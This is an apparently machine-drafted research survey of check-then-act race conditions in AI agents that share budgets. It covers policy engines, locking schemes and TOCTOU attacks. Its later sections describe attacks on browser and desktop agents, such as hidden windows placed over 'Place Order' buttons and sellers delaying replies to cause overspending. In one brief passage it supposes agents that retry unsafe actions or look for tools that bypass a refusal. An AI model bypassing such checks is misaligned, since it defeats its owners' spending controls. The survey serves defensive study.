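ACIDRain tested 12 e-commerce programs for three invariants: stock must match the orders placed, nobody may use a gift voucher beyond its limit, and customers must pay for everything in their order. It found 22 vulnerabilities, nine involving stock, eight involving vouchers and five involving carts. Only Spree had none. The voucher limit is the closest match to an agent's budget. In Magento, OpenCart and Oscar, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by sending several checkout requests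 at once.

Five of the 22 vulnerabilities were "level-based", meaning that the check and the write were in the same transaction but the isolation level was too weak. Four were lost updates and one was a phantom. The serializable level in MySQL or PostgreSQL would have prevented all five. The phantom would have remained in Oracle and SAP HANA, where snapshot isolation was the highest level available.

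The other 17 were "scope-based", meaning that the program spread the check and the write over separate transactions or didn't use transactions at all. Without explicit transactions, databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL treat each statement as its own transaction. No isolation level in any of the four databases would have prevented any of the 17. Magento locked the stock row with SELECT ... FOR UPDATE before changing it, but checked the stock using an earlier read outside the transaction.

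Warszawski and Bailis did not attack live shops, so some owners may have fixed the faults themselves, though none of the documentation the researchers found suggested the necessary changes. In eight of the 22 attacks, they added a 200-millisecond delay between the program and its database. The delay made those attacks much easier than they would be against an ordinary web shop, but an agent can easily leave several seconds between checking a budget and spending from it. The fault can also occur without an attacker. A Magento user who ran 18 copies of the shop's front end replied to the researchers' bug report that one product's stock had gone to −14.

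### Two tool calls are two transactions

Suppose an agent has one tool that reads the budget and another that records a purchase. The first call opens a transaction, reads $70 and commits. The model spends a few seconds on its next step, and the second call then opens a new transaction and adds $20. Even if the database runs everything at the serializable level, three agents can produce this sequence:

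1. A reads $70.
2. B reads $70.
3. C reads $70.
4. A adds $20.
5. B adds $20.
6. C adds $20.

These six transactions ran one at a time, so the sequence is serializable, but the total is $130. The database has no record that A's addition depended on what A had read, because that dependency exists only in the model's context window. This is a scope-based anomaly, so raising the isolation level cannot fix it.

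The harness could keep one transaction open across both calls, but the transaction would then last as long as the model takes to respond. With locks, every other agent would have to wait. With snapshots, the long transaction would often fail. Berenson and colleagues pointed out that a long transaction competing with many short ones is unlikely to be the first to write everything it changes. The PostgreSQL manual recommends against leaving a transaction open while idle, and PostgreSQL has a timeout that disconnects programs that do.

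It is better to give the agent a single tool that runs the conditional update and returns whether it succeeded. The agent can still read the budget first to plan what to buy, but an out-of-date reading can only cause a refusal, not an overspend.

### Safeguards in application code

Many developers protect their data with their own code instead of database transactions. In *Feral Concurrency Control*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2015) studied open-source applications built with Ruby on Rails, a web framework. A Rails developer can declare a rule, such as "usernames must be unique", which the framework checks before saving a record. The researchers found these rules used more than 37 times as often as transactions, and judged up to 86.9% of these uses safe when requests overlap.

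A rule that a name must not be blank and a cap on a single purchase are both safe because they depend only on the record being saved. A uniqueness rule may be unsafe because two requests can both search for a username, find that nobody has it, and save it. A cap on total spending has the same weakness if the framework adds up the purchases before saving a new one, so the 86.9% figure doesn't show that such a cap will hold.

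Some developers write their own locks, or their own checks that data hasn't changed. In *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) spent five person-years studying 91 pieces of such code in eight popular open-source applications. They searched each project for words such as "lock" and "consistency", then read the code by hand. They found errors in 53 of the 91, and 28 had severe consequences, such as charging customers the wrong amount. Developers confirmed 33 of the 53. The proportion may differ in less popular software, but these projects were well maintained and had many users, and 71 of the 91 pieces protected core functions such as checkout and payment.

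The developers avoided ordinary transactions partly because their own locks could cover just the data that mattered, which in some cases made requests up to 1.3 times as fast. But 36 of the 65 pieces of code that used locks had a faulty lock or used it wrongly. In Spree, a SELECT ... FOR UPDATE ran outside any transaction, so the database released the lock as soon as the statement finished. Mastodon, a social network, used locks that expired after a set time, and its code didn't check whether the lock had lasted until the work was done. If an agent held such a lock while waiting for a model to respond, the lock would be especially likely to expire before the agent finished.

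Another 26 pieces used no lock but checked for conflicting changes before saving. In 11 of these, the check and the save were not atomic, so the code still had the check-then-act race it was meant to prevent.

Spree passed Warszawski and Bailis's tests in 2017, yet Tang and colleagues later found errors in all ten pieces of its code that they studied. They read the code of a later version, so they could find faults that the earlier tests of three invariants would have missed. In one case, the functions that served web pages to shoppers took the proper locks, but a second set that did the same jobs and returned JSON, a format meant for other programs, took none. An agent shopping through Spree's programming interface would most likely use the second set.

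## Keeping a policy decision valid until the action commits

The conditional update in the last section prevents overspending, but it puts the spending rule inside the code that records purchases. Organizations can instead keep such rules in a policy engine, a program that checks a request against written rules and returns "allow" or "deny". People can then review or change a rule without touching the payment code. However, other agents can spend money between the engine's answer and the payment.

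### Stale authorization

One such engine, Cedar, decides from the information that the application sends with each request. For a limit on a team's total spending, the application has to look up the total and attach it:

```
spent = read_team_spending()
answer = policy_engine.check(request, spent)
if answer == "allow":
    transfer(sender, receiver, amount)
    add_to_team_spending(amount)
```

This is the same race as in the three website purchases, except that a separate program does the comparison. Peng and Wu call the failure stale authorization, meaning that a system acts on an "allow" after the facts that justified it have changed. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. One agent transfers 1 credit from Alice's account while another transfers 1 credit from Bob's. Either transfer alone would bring the total to 10, which the rule permits, but together they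 bring it to 11.

The two transfers take money from different accounts, so a database that compares only the accounts finds no conflict. They conflict through what Peng and Wu call policy state, the facts the rules depend on. Alice's transfer changes the team total, and the engine has already used the old total to authorize Bob's. Locking each account separately would not help, because neither agent needs the other's account.

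### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu's correctness condition, policy-state serializability, holds if the finished operations fit some one-at-a-time order in which every decision agrees with the rules at that point. For operation i in the order, let Sᵢ be the policy state just before it, rᵢ the request, Qᵢ the facts that the rule looks up, Pᵢ the rule and Eᵢ the effect's change to the policy state. Then the decision dᵢ must satisfy

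dᵢ = Pᵢ(rᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ)),

and the next state must be

Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow", and Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ is "deny".

The order must produce the same effects and final state as the real run. It must also preserve real-time order, so an operation that finished before another began must come first.

In the example, S₁ is 9. If Alice's transfer comes first, 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so the rule allows it and S₂ is 10. Bob's transfer would then bring the total to 11, so the rule denies it. If Bob's transfer comes first, the rule allows it and denies Alice's. Since no order allows both transfers, a run that commits both violates the condition.

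Ordinary serializability allows this, since the six transactions that spent $130 were serializable. Policy-state serializability treats the decision and its effect as one operation in the serial order, so the $130 run does not satisfy it.

The real-time requirement matters when a fact the rules depend on changes, such as a spending limit. If a manager lowers the limit at noon, the system can't justify a one o'clock purchase by treating it as if it happened before the change. The condition also covers refusals. A system that denied every request would never overspend, but it would violate the condition by refusing requests that the rules allow.

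*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) defines a stricter condition called cognitive serializability, which requires everything the agent used in its reasoning to be unchanged when the action commits. If an agent ordering supplies has read the stock level and the level then changes, the order can't go through, even if there is plenty of money left. He and Yu also define a weaker version that rechecks the finished order against current facts. This weaker kind of check is enough for a spending cap, because the cap doesn't depend on why the agent wanted to buy.

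### How MasuGate works

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes MasuGate, Peng and Wu's prototype, which they called Provenact in its first version. MasuGate keeps the rules in a small policy language and relies on a provider, the trusted code that owns the data and carries out the effect. The provider declares which scopes each fact and effect involves. A scope names a piece of policy state, such as `team-budget:research`, and doesn't have to match a database row.

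A transfer goes through these steps:

1. MasuGate identifies the agent, the action and its details.
2. It collects the scopes of every fact the rule may read and of everything the effect reads or writes.
3. It locks those scopes.
4. It applies the rule to the current facts.
5. If the answer is "allow", it carries out the transfer and commits before releasing the locks. If the answer is "deny", it records the refusal.

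The agent receives the outcome of the transfer, not an "allow" that it could use later. Alice's and Bob's transfers both need the scope for the team's budget, so Bob's waits until Alice's has committed. The rule then counts 10 credits as already spent. Another team's transfer uses a different scope and doesn't wait. The policy language forbids loops, changes to data and calls to arbitrary code so that MasuGate can find the scopes in advance.

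Peng and Wu prove that this gives policy-state serializability. They order operations by when each one commits its effect or records its refusal. This happens between the operation's start and end, so the order respects real time. Any other effect that could change a fact the rule has read must share a scope with the action, so the locks keep that effect from committing between the decision and the action.

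The proof requires the declared scopes to cover everything the rule reads and everything the effect reads or writes. Declaring extra scopes only adds waiting, but omitting a needed one breaks the guarantee without warning. MasuGate rejects a fact or effect that has no declaration, but it can't detect an incomplete one. The guarantee also fails if someone changes the budget outside MasuGate, such as with an administrator's script.

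MasuGate can commit a transfer and its budget entry together because both are in the same database, but it cannot do this for the website purchases, where a font company's card charge happens outside that database. For actions outside the database, Peng and Wu recommend setting the money aside first and settling the record once the outcome is known, but they leave designing and testing that procedure to future work.

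### Tests of MasuGate

In the main test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Committed | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then act | 79.4 | 176.6 |
| Cedar, with the total attached to each request | 80.8 | 175.2 |
| One global lock | 50 | 206 |
| Hand-written transaction | 50 | 206 |
| MasuGate | 50 | 206 |

Cedar applied its rule correctly to the totals it received, but those totals were out of date. The worst run committed 31 transfers too many, which is the most that the earlier bound on overspending, B + (n − 1)c, allows when 32 equal transfers are in flight. Two of the paper's other tests used 32 clients.

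A global lock and a hand-written transaction were just as safe as MasuGate, but the global lock's drawback is that it is slower. To test speed, Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers from 32 clients, spread over 16 scopes, and varied how long each transfer held its locks.

| Extra time under the lock | Global lock | Hand-written transaction | MasuGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | About 102 per second | 88.8 per second | 88.9 per second |
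| 10 ms | 52.7 per second | About 93 per second | 86.4 per second |

The global lock was the fastest when there was almost no work to protect. When the work took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate was 1.64 times as fast as the global lock because transfers in different scopes could overlap. The gap would widen with slower effects. If each purchase held a global lock for one second while waiting for a seller, the whole system could make at most one purchase per second. But scopes don't speed up agents that share a budget, since they all need the same scope and have to take turns. The hand-written transaction seemed to speed up when each transfer had more work to do, which is probably noise, so differences of a few percent mean little here.

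The argument for MasuGate over a hand-written transaction is convenience. Peng and Wu made five changes to the rules, such as adding a limit for each agent. With MasuGate, they changed 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code, compared with 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version. The amount of editing was the same, but with MasuGate most of it was in the policy, where a mistake is easier to find.

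### Waiting for a person to approve

Some rules require a person to approve a request, which may take minutes or hours. Another agent may spend the money during that time, so the approval may no longer be valid when it arrives. Peng and Wu tested two remedies, which were rechecking the rule when the approval arrives (revalidation) and protecting the budget during the wait. The system can protect the budget with a hold, which makes every other operation in the same scope wait for the decision. It can also use a reservation, which sets aside only the amount requested, so the system can immediately refuse another request that needs the same money.

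The tests ran 64 clients across up to 64 teams, and a tenth of the transfers waited one second for approval. The last two columns give the share of unrelated transfers that finished during that second.

| Method | Approvals invalidated | Unrelated work, 8 teams | Unrelated work, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock kept during the wait | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock, then recheck | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |
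| MasuGate, recheck | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, hold | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reservation | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

Revalidation never let spending exceed the limit, but it refused purchases that a person had approved, because a competing purchase had already used the money. The 100% figure comes from a test in which there was always a competing purchase, so it does not predict what would happen in an ordinary office. The low percentages at 64 teams are partly due to queues in the prototype.

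For money, a reservation is usually better than a hold. In a smaller test with one pending approval, a hold kept a competing transfer waiting for about a second before refusing it, and with a real manager that wait could last hours. A reservation refuses the competing transfer immediately, but if the manager then rejects the pending one, the competing transfer has been refused even though the money was never spent. Reservations work only for things that agents use up, such as money or stock. A risk score can't be reserved, so a rule that depends on one needs a hold or a recheck.

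### A cost guard that protected only its own total

The last MasuGate experiment imitated a purchasing department with 256 workflows, 8 teams and 16 items. Each workflow cost $0.10 to run, and each agent had a daily limit of $1.00. The busiest agent could run two more workflows within its limit, and the busiest team had enough budget left for one more order.

Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another tool for applying rules to agents. Microsoft's toolkit includes CostGuard, which checks and charges an agent's daily cost in one atomic step, and it kept every agent within its daily limit in all five runs. But in the tested setup, the toolkit's policy engine checked team budgets and stock before the database changed them, and each run ended with one team over budget and one item oversold. Microsoft's toolkit committed 71.6 workflows on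 average, of which 59.0 were valid. Omnigent committed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid, and let agents exceed daily limits, team budgets and stock. MasuGate committed 70.6, and all of them were valid.

An atomic counter therefore protects only the total it keeps. A company could use a product with a reliable spending cap and still overspend a departmental budget that the product reads from another system.

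All of these tests used scripts instead of language models. Scripts are good evidence for the race, since it depends on the timing of requests and not on how an agent chose them. They also let the researchers set the amount of conflict. But they can't show how often real agents compete for the same money, or what a model does after a refusal, such as trying again or looking for a tool that bypasses the check.

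### Agents that think for minutes

MasuGate locks a scope only while it decides and acts, so a slow model doesn't hold up other agents. It is harder to make an agent's whole run serializable, including the plan it made from what it read. The classical methods are two-phase locking, which keeps locks until the transaction finishes, and optimistic control, which runs the transaction without locks, checks at the end whether anything it read has changed, and restarts it if so.

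Both methods are designed for short transactions. An agent that plans for five minutes either holds its locks for that long or risks losing five minutes of paid model output to a failed check. Agents also read a lot of data, for example when searching a whole code repository, which creates more conflicts under either method.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these drawbacks on ten tasks from two existing benchmarks, giving each agent a partner whose work conflicted with its own. Uncoordinated agents got the right result in 13% of trials. With two-phase locking, agents deadlocked (each waited for a lock the other held) 0.81 times per trial, and the pair finished 1.04 times as fast as if they had worked one after the other. Optimistic control was 0.93 times as fast as working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

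*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reports lower overhead in 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Optimistic checks increased token use by about 8% in one workload and added no detectable overhead in most comparisons. Locking raised token use to at most 1.6 times the baseline with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude. However, in one of the three workloads, both methods dropped one agent's conflicting write and no agent redid the work, which accounts for part of the low overhead.

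A separate test by Khan did count the repeated work. In 155 paired sessions, token costs rose by about 1.08 times the abort rate, or roughly one extra model response per abort. A 10% abort rate would therefore raise the bill by about 11%. The two papers are easier to reconcile because Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that nearly always conflicted, and each restart in their tests discarded a whole run instead of one response.

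### CoAgent's repairs

CoAgent lets the model decide how much work to redo. It fixes an order for the agents before they start, and each tool declares what it reads and writes. Changes take effect immediately. If an agent earlier in the order changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent judges whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value. If changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them with reverse actions the tools prepared beforehand, then applies them in the right order.

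Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep overturning each other's work. If one agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x, each agent's new value would prompt the other agent to start again.

In one test, agent A had to repair three services that were running a faulty software version. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of them, using whatever version the service was running. B read the faulty version before A replaced it, and A had listed the services before B's copy existed. Without coordination, both agents reported success, but the copy still had the fault.

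| Method | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty copy |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

Optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of B's work. CoAgent notified B of the new version, and B changed only that one setting, finishing the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change. Over all ten tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of the 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether a change mattered to its task. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, and the researchers expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes.

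Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, instead has a central service compare the facts behind each proposal with the current ones. If a relevant fact has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from a saved starting point. This wastes more model output than a targeted repair, but an agent that misunderstands the conflict can't get the old proposal accepted.

Even CoAgent blocks payments and emails until every agent earlier in the order has finished, because nothing can reverse them. Three shopping agents would lose much of the benefit of running in parallel. Waiting also doesn't enforce a cap by itself. In the website example, agent B would learn that A's purchase had raised the total to $90, but B's model would still have to infer that it could no longer spend $20.

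### Safe actions refused because something changed

A simple guard refuses an action if its record has changed since the agent read it. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example showing that this can be needlessly strict. An agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit. The refund is still fine if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but the agent must not proceed if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. All four changes give some record a new version number, so a new number alone doesn't show whether the refund is still valid.

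In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied how often guards refuse safe actions. They paired harmful changes with harmless ones for 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In the PostgreSQL tests, they made each change at the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write if the guard left a gap there.

| Guard | What makes it refuse | Harmless changes that caused a refusal | Unsafe writes |
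|---|---|---|---|
| Global counter | Any change it counts | 100% | 0% |
| Record version | A new version of the target record | 80% | 0% |
| Stated conditions | A condition that is no longer true | 0% | 0% |
| Separate check before writing | A condition that was false at the earlier check | 0% | 45.5% |

The 80% is a result of the test's design, because four of the five kinds of harmless change updated the record's version. The separate check failed because the change came just after it, as in the policy-engine code.

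For a budget, the guard that tests stated conditions is the conditional update from the last section. If $10 of the $100 budget has been spent, it allows three simultaneous $20 purchases, because together they bring the total to $70. A version check would accept the first and reject the other two because the total had changed, even though the budget could cover them.

But a guard can check only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the stated conditions left out, and the guard that checks those conditions missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the target record. All three guards missed the other two, which changed a different table. One was an exhausted quota, which is the same kind of rule as a budget. In the other, a file gained a new user just before an agent deleted it. Adding a query of the second table failed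 to prevent this in all 100 trials where the two programs overlapped. The deletion became safe when both programs had to lock the same row first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

A version check also needs a trustworthy version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number from the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number matched the record's new version. When the software around the model kept the number instead, there were no unsafe writes.

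The wording of a refusal also affected how often models retried an unsafe action. After a harmful change, four small models retried the action 48.2% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed and the models then read a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. Even with a clear message, the guard still has to block the remaining attempts.

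### Can a model's judgement enforce a hard limit?

Five misjudged trials out of 100 may be acceptable for a task that somebody will review. For a cap that must never fail, the errors add up. If a model misjudged 5% of conflicts independently, the chance of at least one mistake in k conflicts would be

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 64% for 20 conflicts and over 99% for 100. Not every mistake would break a budget, and a stronger model would do better. But to have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 conflicts without a mistake, the model could misjudge only about one in 100,000. Showing that its error rate was that low would take roughly 300,000 trials without a single error, and the result might not hold for unfamiliar cases or for a seller who writes text to mislead the agent. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) leaves language models out of its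 conflict decisions partly because attackers can adapt their text to fool a model acting as judge.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the models' own confidence distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance. Those models had no information that anything had changed, so the result is weaker evidence about an agent that has received a notification. It still rules out using confidence as a substitute for reading the current total.

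Even if an agent judges correctly, total spending can change before it pays. Suppose CoAgent notifies agent B that total spending has risen from $40 to $60, under the cap of $100. B correctly concludes that its $20 purchase still fits, but takes five seconds to do so, and meanwhile two other agents spend $15 each. The total is now $90, and B's purchase brings it to $110. The payment therefore still needs an atomic check against the cap, and once that check exists, enforcing the cap no longer depends on the model's judgement.

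The model's judgement is still useful. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents use their understanding of conflicts to resolve them, while ordinary deterministic software provides the guarantees. An agent that learns the budget has shrunk can look for a cheaper font, or decide that the photographs matter more. If it is wrong, the company loses some time or a useful purchase. The agent should be free to cancel a purchase that the software would allow, but never to override the software's refusal.

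Some rules have no such test. "Buy only what the website needs" requires judgement from a person or a model, and a lock can't make that judgement reliable. A developer can still limit the damage by adding conditions that software can check, such as a list of approved sellers and the $100 cap. A model might still buy the wrong photographs, but it couldn't spend more than $100 on them.

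## Attacks between the check and the use

The overspending in the website example can happen through bad timing alone. Security researchers call this fault TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it still held. Researchers are mainly concerned with attackers who cause the change on purpose. An attacker can choose when to strike, try again after a failure and often lengthen the gap between the check and the use.

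Suppose a company's agents start a $20 purchase every ten seconds, all from one seller, and add each purchase to the total once the seller replies. If replies take one second, the purchases never overlap and the budget check works. If the seller delays each reply by a minute, about six purchases will be pending at once. By the earlier bound, B + (n − 1)c, spending could then exceed the cap by 5 × $20 = $100. The seller can do this without breaking into any system, and earns money on every extra order.

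### A file name is not a file

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces the fault to studies of operating systems from the 1970s. Its standard example comes from Unix, where some programs run with an administrator's powers on behalf of ordinary users. Before such a program opens a file that a user has named, it must check that the user has permission to open it. The program checks the file name with one call, `access`, and opens the file with another, `open`. Between the two calls, the user can make the name refer to a different file, such as the system's password file. The program then opens the password file with full powers, although it checked permission only for the original file.

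According to Bishop and Dilger, an attack requires a gap between two steps, the second of which relies on the first, and someone untrusted who can change the relevant fact during that gap. If only the administrator can change the folders that lead to a file, the gap is harmless. Likewise, a slow budget check is harmless if nobody else can spend from the budget.

The safer method relies on file descriptors. When a program opens a file, Unix gives it a descriptor, which stays tied to that file even if someone reassigns the name. Two steps that use the same descriptor therefore act on the same file.

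A file descriptor fixes only which file a program uses, but another program can still change the file's contents. Similarly, an agent can update the right row of a budget table even though the total in that row has changed since the agent checked it. To prevent this, the software also has to protect the data it checked, with a lock or a conditional update.

### Making the race harder to win

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no arrangement of the existing calls could reliably fix the problem. They assumed that a program can check permission only by file name, that no call both checks permission and hands over the file, and that the attacker can win every race. Such an attacker can put the harmless file in place before each check and the protected file in place before each other call. Every check succeeds and every other call finds the same protected file,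 so the program detects no inconsistency, however many calls it makes.

They then dropped the assumption that the attacker wins every race, because in their tests most attempts on an ordinary check-and-open failed.

| Machine | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, one processor | 1,500,000 | 1 |
| FreeBSD, one processor | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| Sun workstation from the early 1990s, one processor | 1,000,000 | 1,316 |
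| Sun workstation, two processors | 1,000,000 | 117,573 |

Even the low success rates are not very reassuring. A million attempts on the FreeBSD machine took about 13 hours, so the attack succeeded roughly once an hour.

Dean and Hu proposed repeating the check and the opening k more times and requiring every opening to reach the same file. That makes 2k + 2 calls, and the attacker has to swap the files between each call and the next. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the chance of winning them all is about

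p²ᵏ⁺¹.

With seven repeats there are 15 races, and Dean and Hu put the attacker's chance of success below 10⁻¹⁵. At the 12% rate on the two-processor machine, the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁴, which is higher than their bound but still negligible.

The defense works only if p stays small. In 2005, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues raised it almost to 1 in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They gave the program file names that took so long to look up that it had to wait for the disk in the middle of each call. They also found a way to tell when each call had begun, so the random delays meant to stop an attacker from timing the calls didn't help. Against seven repeats, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. Against 1,000 repeats on Linux, it still succeeded in 83 of 100.

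The reliable fix is to have a helper process with only the user's own permissions open the file. The operating system then checks permission as part of opening the file, which leaves no gap to attack. On Linux, Borisov and colleagues measured 135 microseconds for this method, compared with 30 for repeating the check seven times and 393 for repeating it a hundred times. Dozens of repeated checks can therefore take longer than using the helper process and still fail to stop an attack.

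### Races against websites

Web shops have the same weakness. Warszawski and Bailis spent gift cards more than once in their test shops. In a talk, the security researcher James Kettle lists transfers, withdrawals, vouchers and discount codes among the familiar targets of such attacks.

Kettle's accompanying article, *Smashing the state machine*, describes a test of an online shop where a customer could pay, add another item to the basket before the confirmation page loaded, and get that item free. Another test involved GitLab, a code-hosting site where project owners invite members by email. Six identical invitations produced one email when sent one after another and two when sent at the same moment, although GitLab rejected five of the simultaneous requests because the address was "already taken". Kettle used this to hide an administrator's invitation behind an ordinary one, so that revoking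 the ordinary invitation revealed the other. These were researchers' tests rather than thefts, and Kettle rated the GitLab flaw as minor.

Such flaws were once hard to exploit from far away, because a website may be vulnerable for only about a millisecond and the internet delays each message by a slightly different amount. In 2023, Kettle got around this by sending most of each of 20 to 30 requests in advance, then completing them all with a single network packet. In a benchmark from Melbourne to Dublin, the requests in a batch of 20 typically started within 1 millisecond of each other, compared with 4 milliseconds for the best earlier method. The technique cut the time to reproduce one real flaw from over two hours to about 30 seconds. RyotaK's *Beyond the Limit* (2024) extended it beyond its original limit on request size.

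A developer who has never seen a race in ordinary use can't conclude much about what an attacker could do. Agents may also send simultaneous requests accidentally, for example when a lead agent starts 20 subagents that all reach the checkout together.

### The first benchmark for agents

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of TOCTOU in AI agents. Lilienthal and Hong began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, and dropped those that were about malicious instructions or needed only one tool call. They read the reference solutions to the remaining 66 tasks and labelled 56 of them vulnerable because one call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. Since they based the labels on reading solutions and not on running attacks, the labels mean only that a badly timed change could matter.

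They tried three defences with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Watching for risky pairs of tools.** GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and listed pairs that could form a race, and a monitor looked for those pairs. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and only 14% in the agent's own plans.
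- **Fusing tools.** The software joined a risky pair into one tool, so the model no longer had to think between the two calls.

With all three in use, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of 66 plans, or 83%, as vulnerable. A likely explanation is that it counts only what the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about 8, and 8 of 66 is 12%. If so, it leaves out many vulnerable runs. The fall from 12% to 8% is also small, about three tasks.

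Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, but their evidence shows only that the gap got shorter. Fusing the budget check with the purchase would produce the same code that let three agents spend $130, even though no model ran between its steps. Fusion removes an agent's own thinking from the gap, but other agents can still act during it. The fused tool is atomic only if it also takes a lock or uses something like a conditional update. Such a step need not be slow, since a write that checked its own conditions took a median of 0.19 milliseconds in Zheng and colleagues' database tests.

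Shortening the gap between the check and the use helps against accidents. If unrelated changes arrive at random times, cutting the gap by 95% cuts the chance of a collision by about as much. A shorter gap helps far less against an attacker who can tell when the tool is running.

### Ten browser agents

Few papers on agents use the term TOCTOU so far. Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers by topic and placed only two in this category, in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*. But Rashidi searched mainly with security terms, and other researchers study the same fault as a database problem.

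One of the two is Lilienthal and Hong's. The other is *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), in which Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that can use a web browser. They built nine test pages that changed while the model was thinking, and added five cases on real sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent was about to click | 7 of 10 |
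| Information | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time login code expires | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes find a button by its identity in the page's code, while the other seven click at a position on the screen. If a pop-up appears, an agent that identifies the button either reaches the right one or fails. This gave no protection when the button stayed the same but the price beside it changed, because the agent, like a program holding a file descriptor, had the right object but outdated information about it.

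Some of these failures are more serious than others. When a login code expired, the website's own check rejected it, and the agent lost only time. In two of the real-site cases, the agent failed if it reported a share or bitcoin price that had since changed. Only the ticket case and a similar auction case break a spending limit.

Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to one of the agents, OpenAI's sample program. The defence is software that watches the page while the model computes its next action and cancels the click if anything relevant has changed. The agent had failed in all 14 cases, and a warning in its prompt made no measurable difference. With the defence, it passed all ten runs of each case, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

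About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click. To see how often an attacker could exploit that gap, the researchers ran two sets of 1,000 trials in which the page changed 10 to 15 seconds after the agent first looked at it. The attack succeeded twice with a fixed delay and three times with a random one. At those rates, a dishonest shop could expect two or three successes for every 1,000 agents that visited.

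Jiang and colleagues consider the gap between the check and the use impractical to exploit because an attacker can't observe how long the model will take. Dean and Hu relied on a similar assumption when they added random delays, but that assumption failed once Borisov and colleagues found a way to follow the program's progress. Nobody has shown that an attacker can follow a browser agent's progress, but the low success rate depends on attackers being unable to do so.

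The defence also checks only the page, so it cannot detect a seller raising the price on its server while still displaying the old one. It can cancel a safe purchase because an advertisement has refreshed, much as a version check refuses an action after a harmless edit.

### Looking at the screen again

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, studied agents that control a whole desktop by looking at screenshots. Over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the time from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Android phones that shares Lilienthal and Hong's title, identifies the assumption behind such agents that the screen does not change between the screenshot and the action.

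In the most effective attack on Claude, a hidden window appeared over a shop's "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude clicked the attacker's window in all 45 trials. GPT-4o did so in 57.8% and Qwen3.6-plus in none, only because those models aimed slightly lower. The attacker must already have a program running on the user's computer, which would make many other attacks possible.

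Just before each click, Xu's defence checks whether the screen or the list of open windows has changed. It stopped the attack in all 180 trials that used windows or notifications, but this overstates its effect, because 90 of those trials used small banners or dialog boxes, which had not diverted any clicks even without the defence. It stopped almost none of the attacks that put an invisible layer over a web page, because the layer did not change how the screen looked.

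Set beside the older attacks, the gaps in agent systems are very long.

| Setting | Approximate gap |
|---|---|
| Checking and opening a file on Linux | At most 0.000003 s |
| Vulnerable moment in a web request | 0.001 s |
| Two tool calls, fused | 0.08 s |
| Browser agent with a last-moment check | 0.13 s |
| Two tool calls with a model between them | 1.77 s |
| Desktop agent | 6.51 s |

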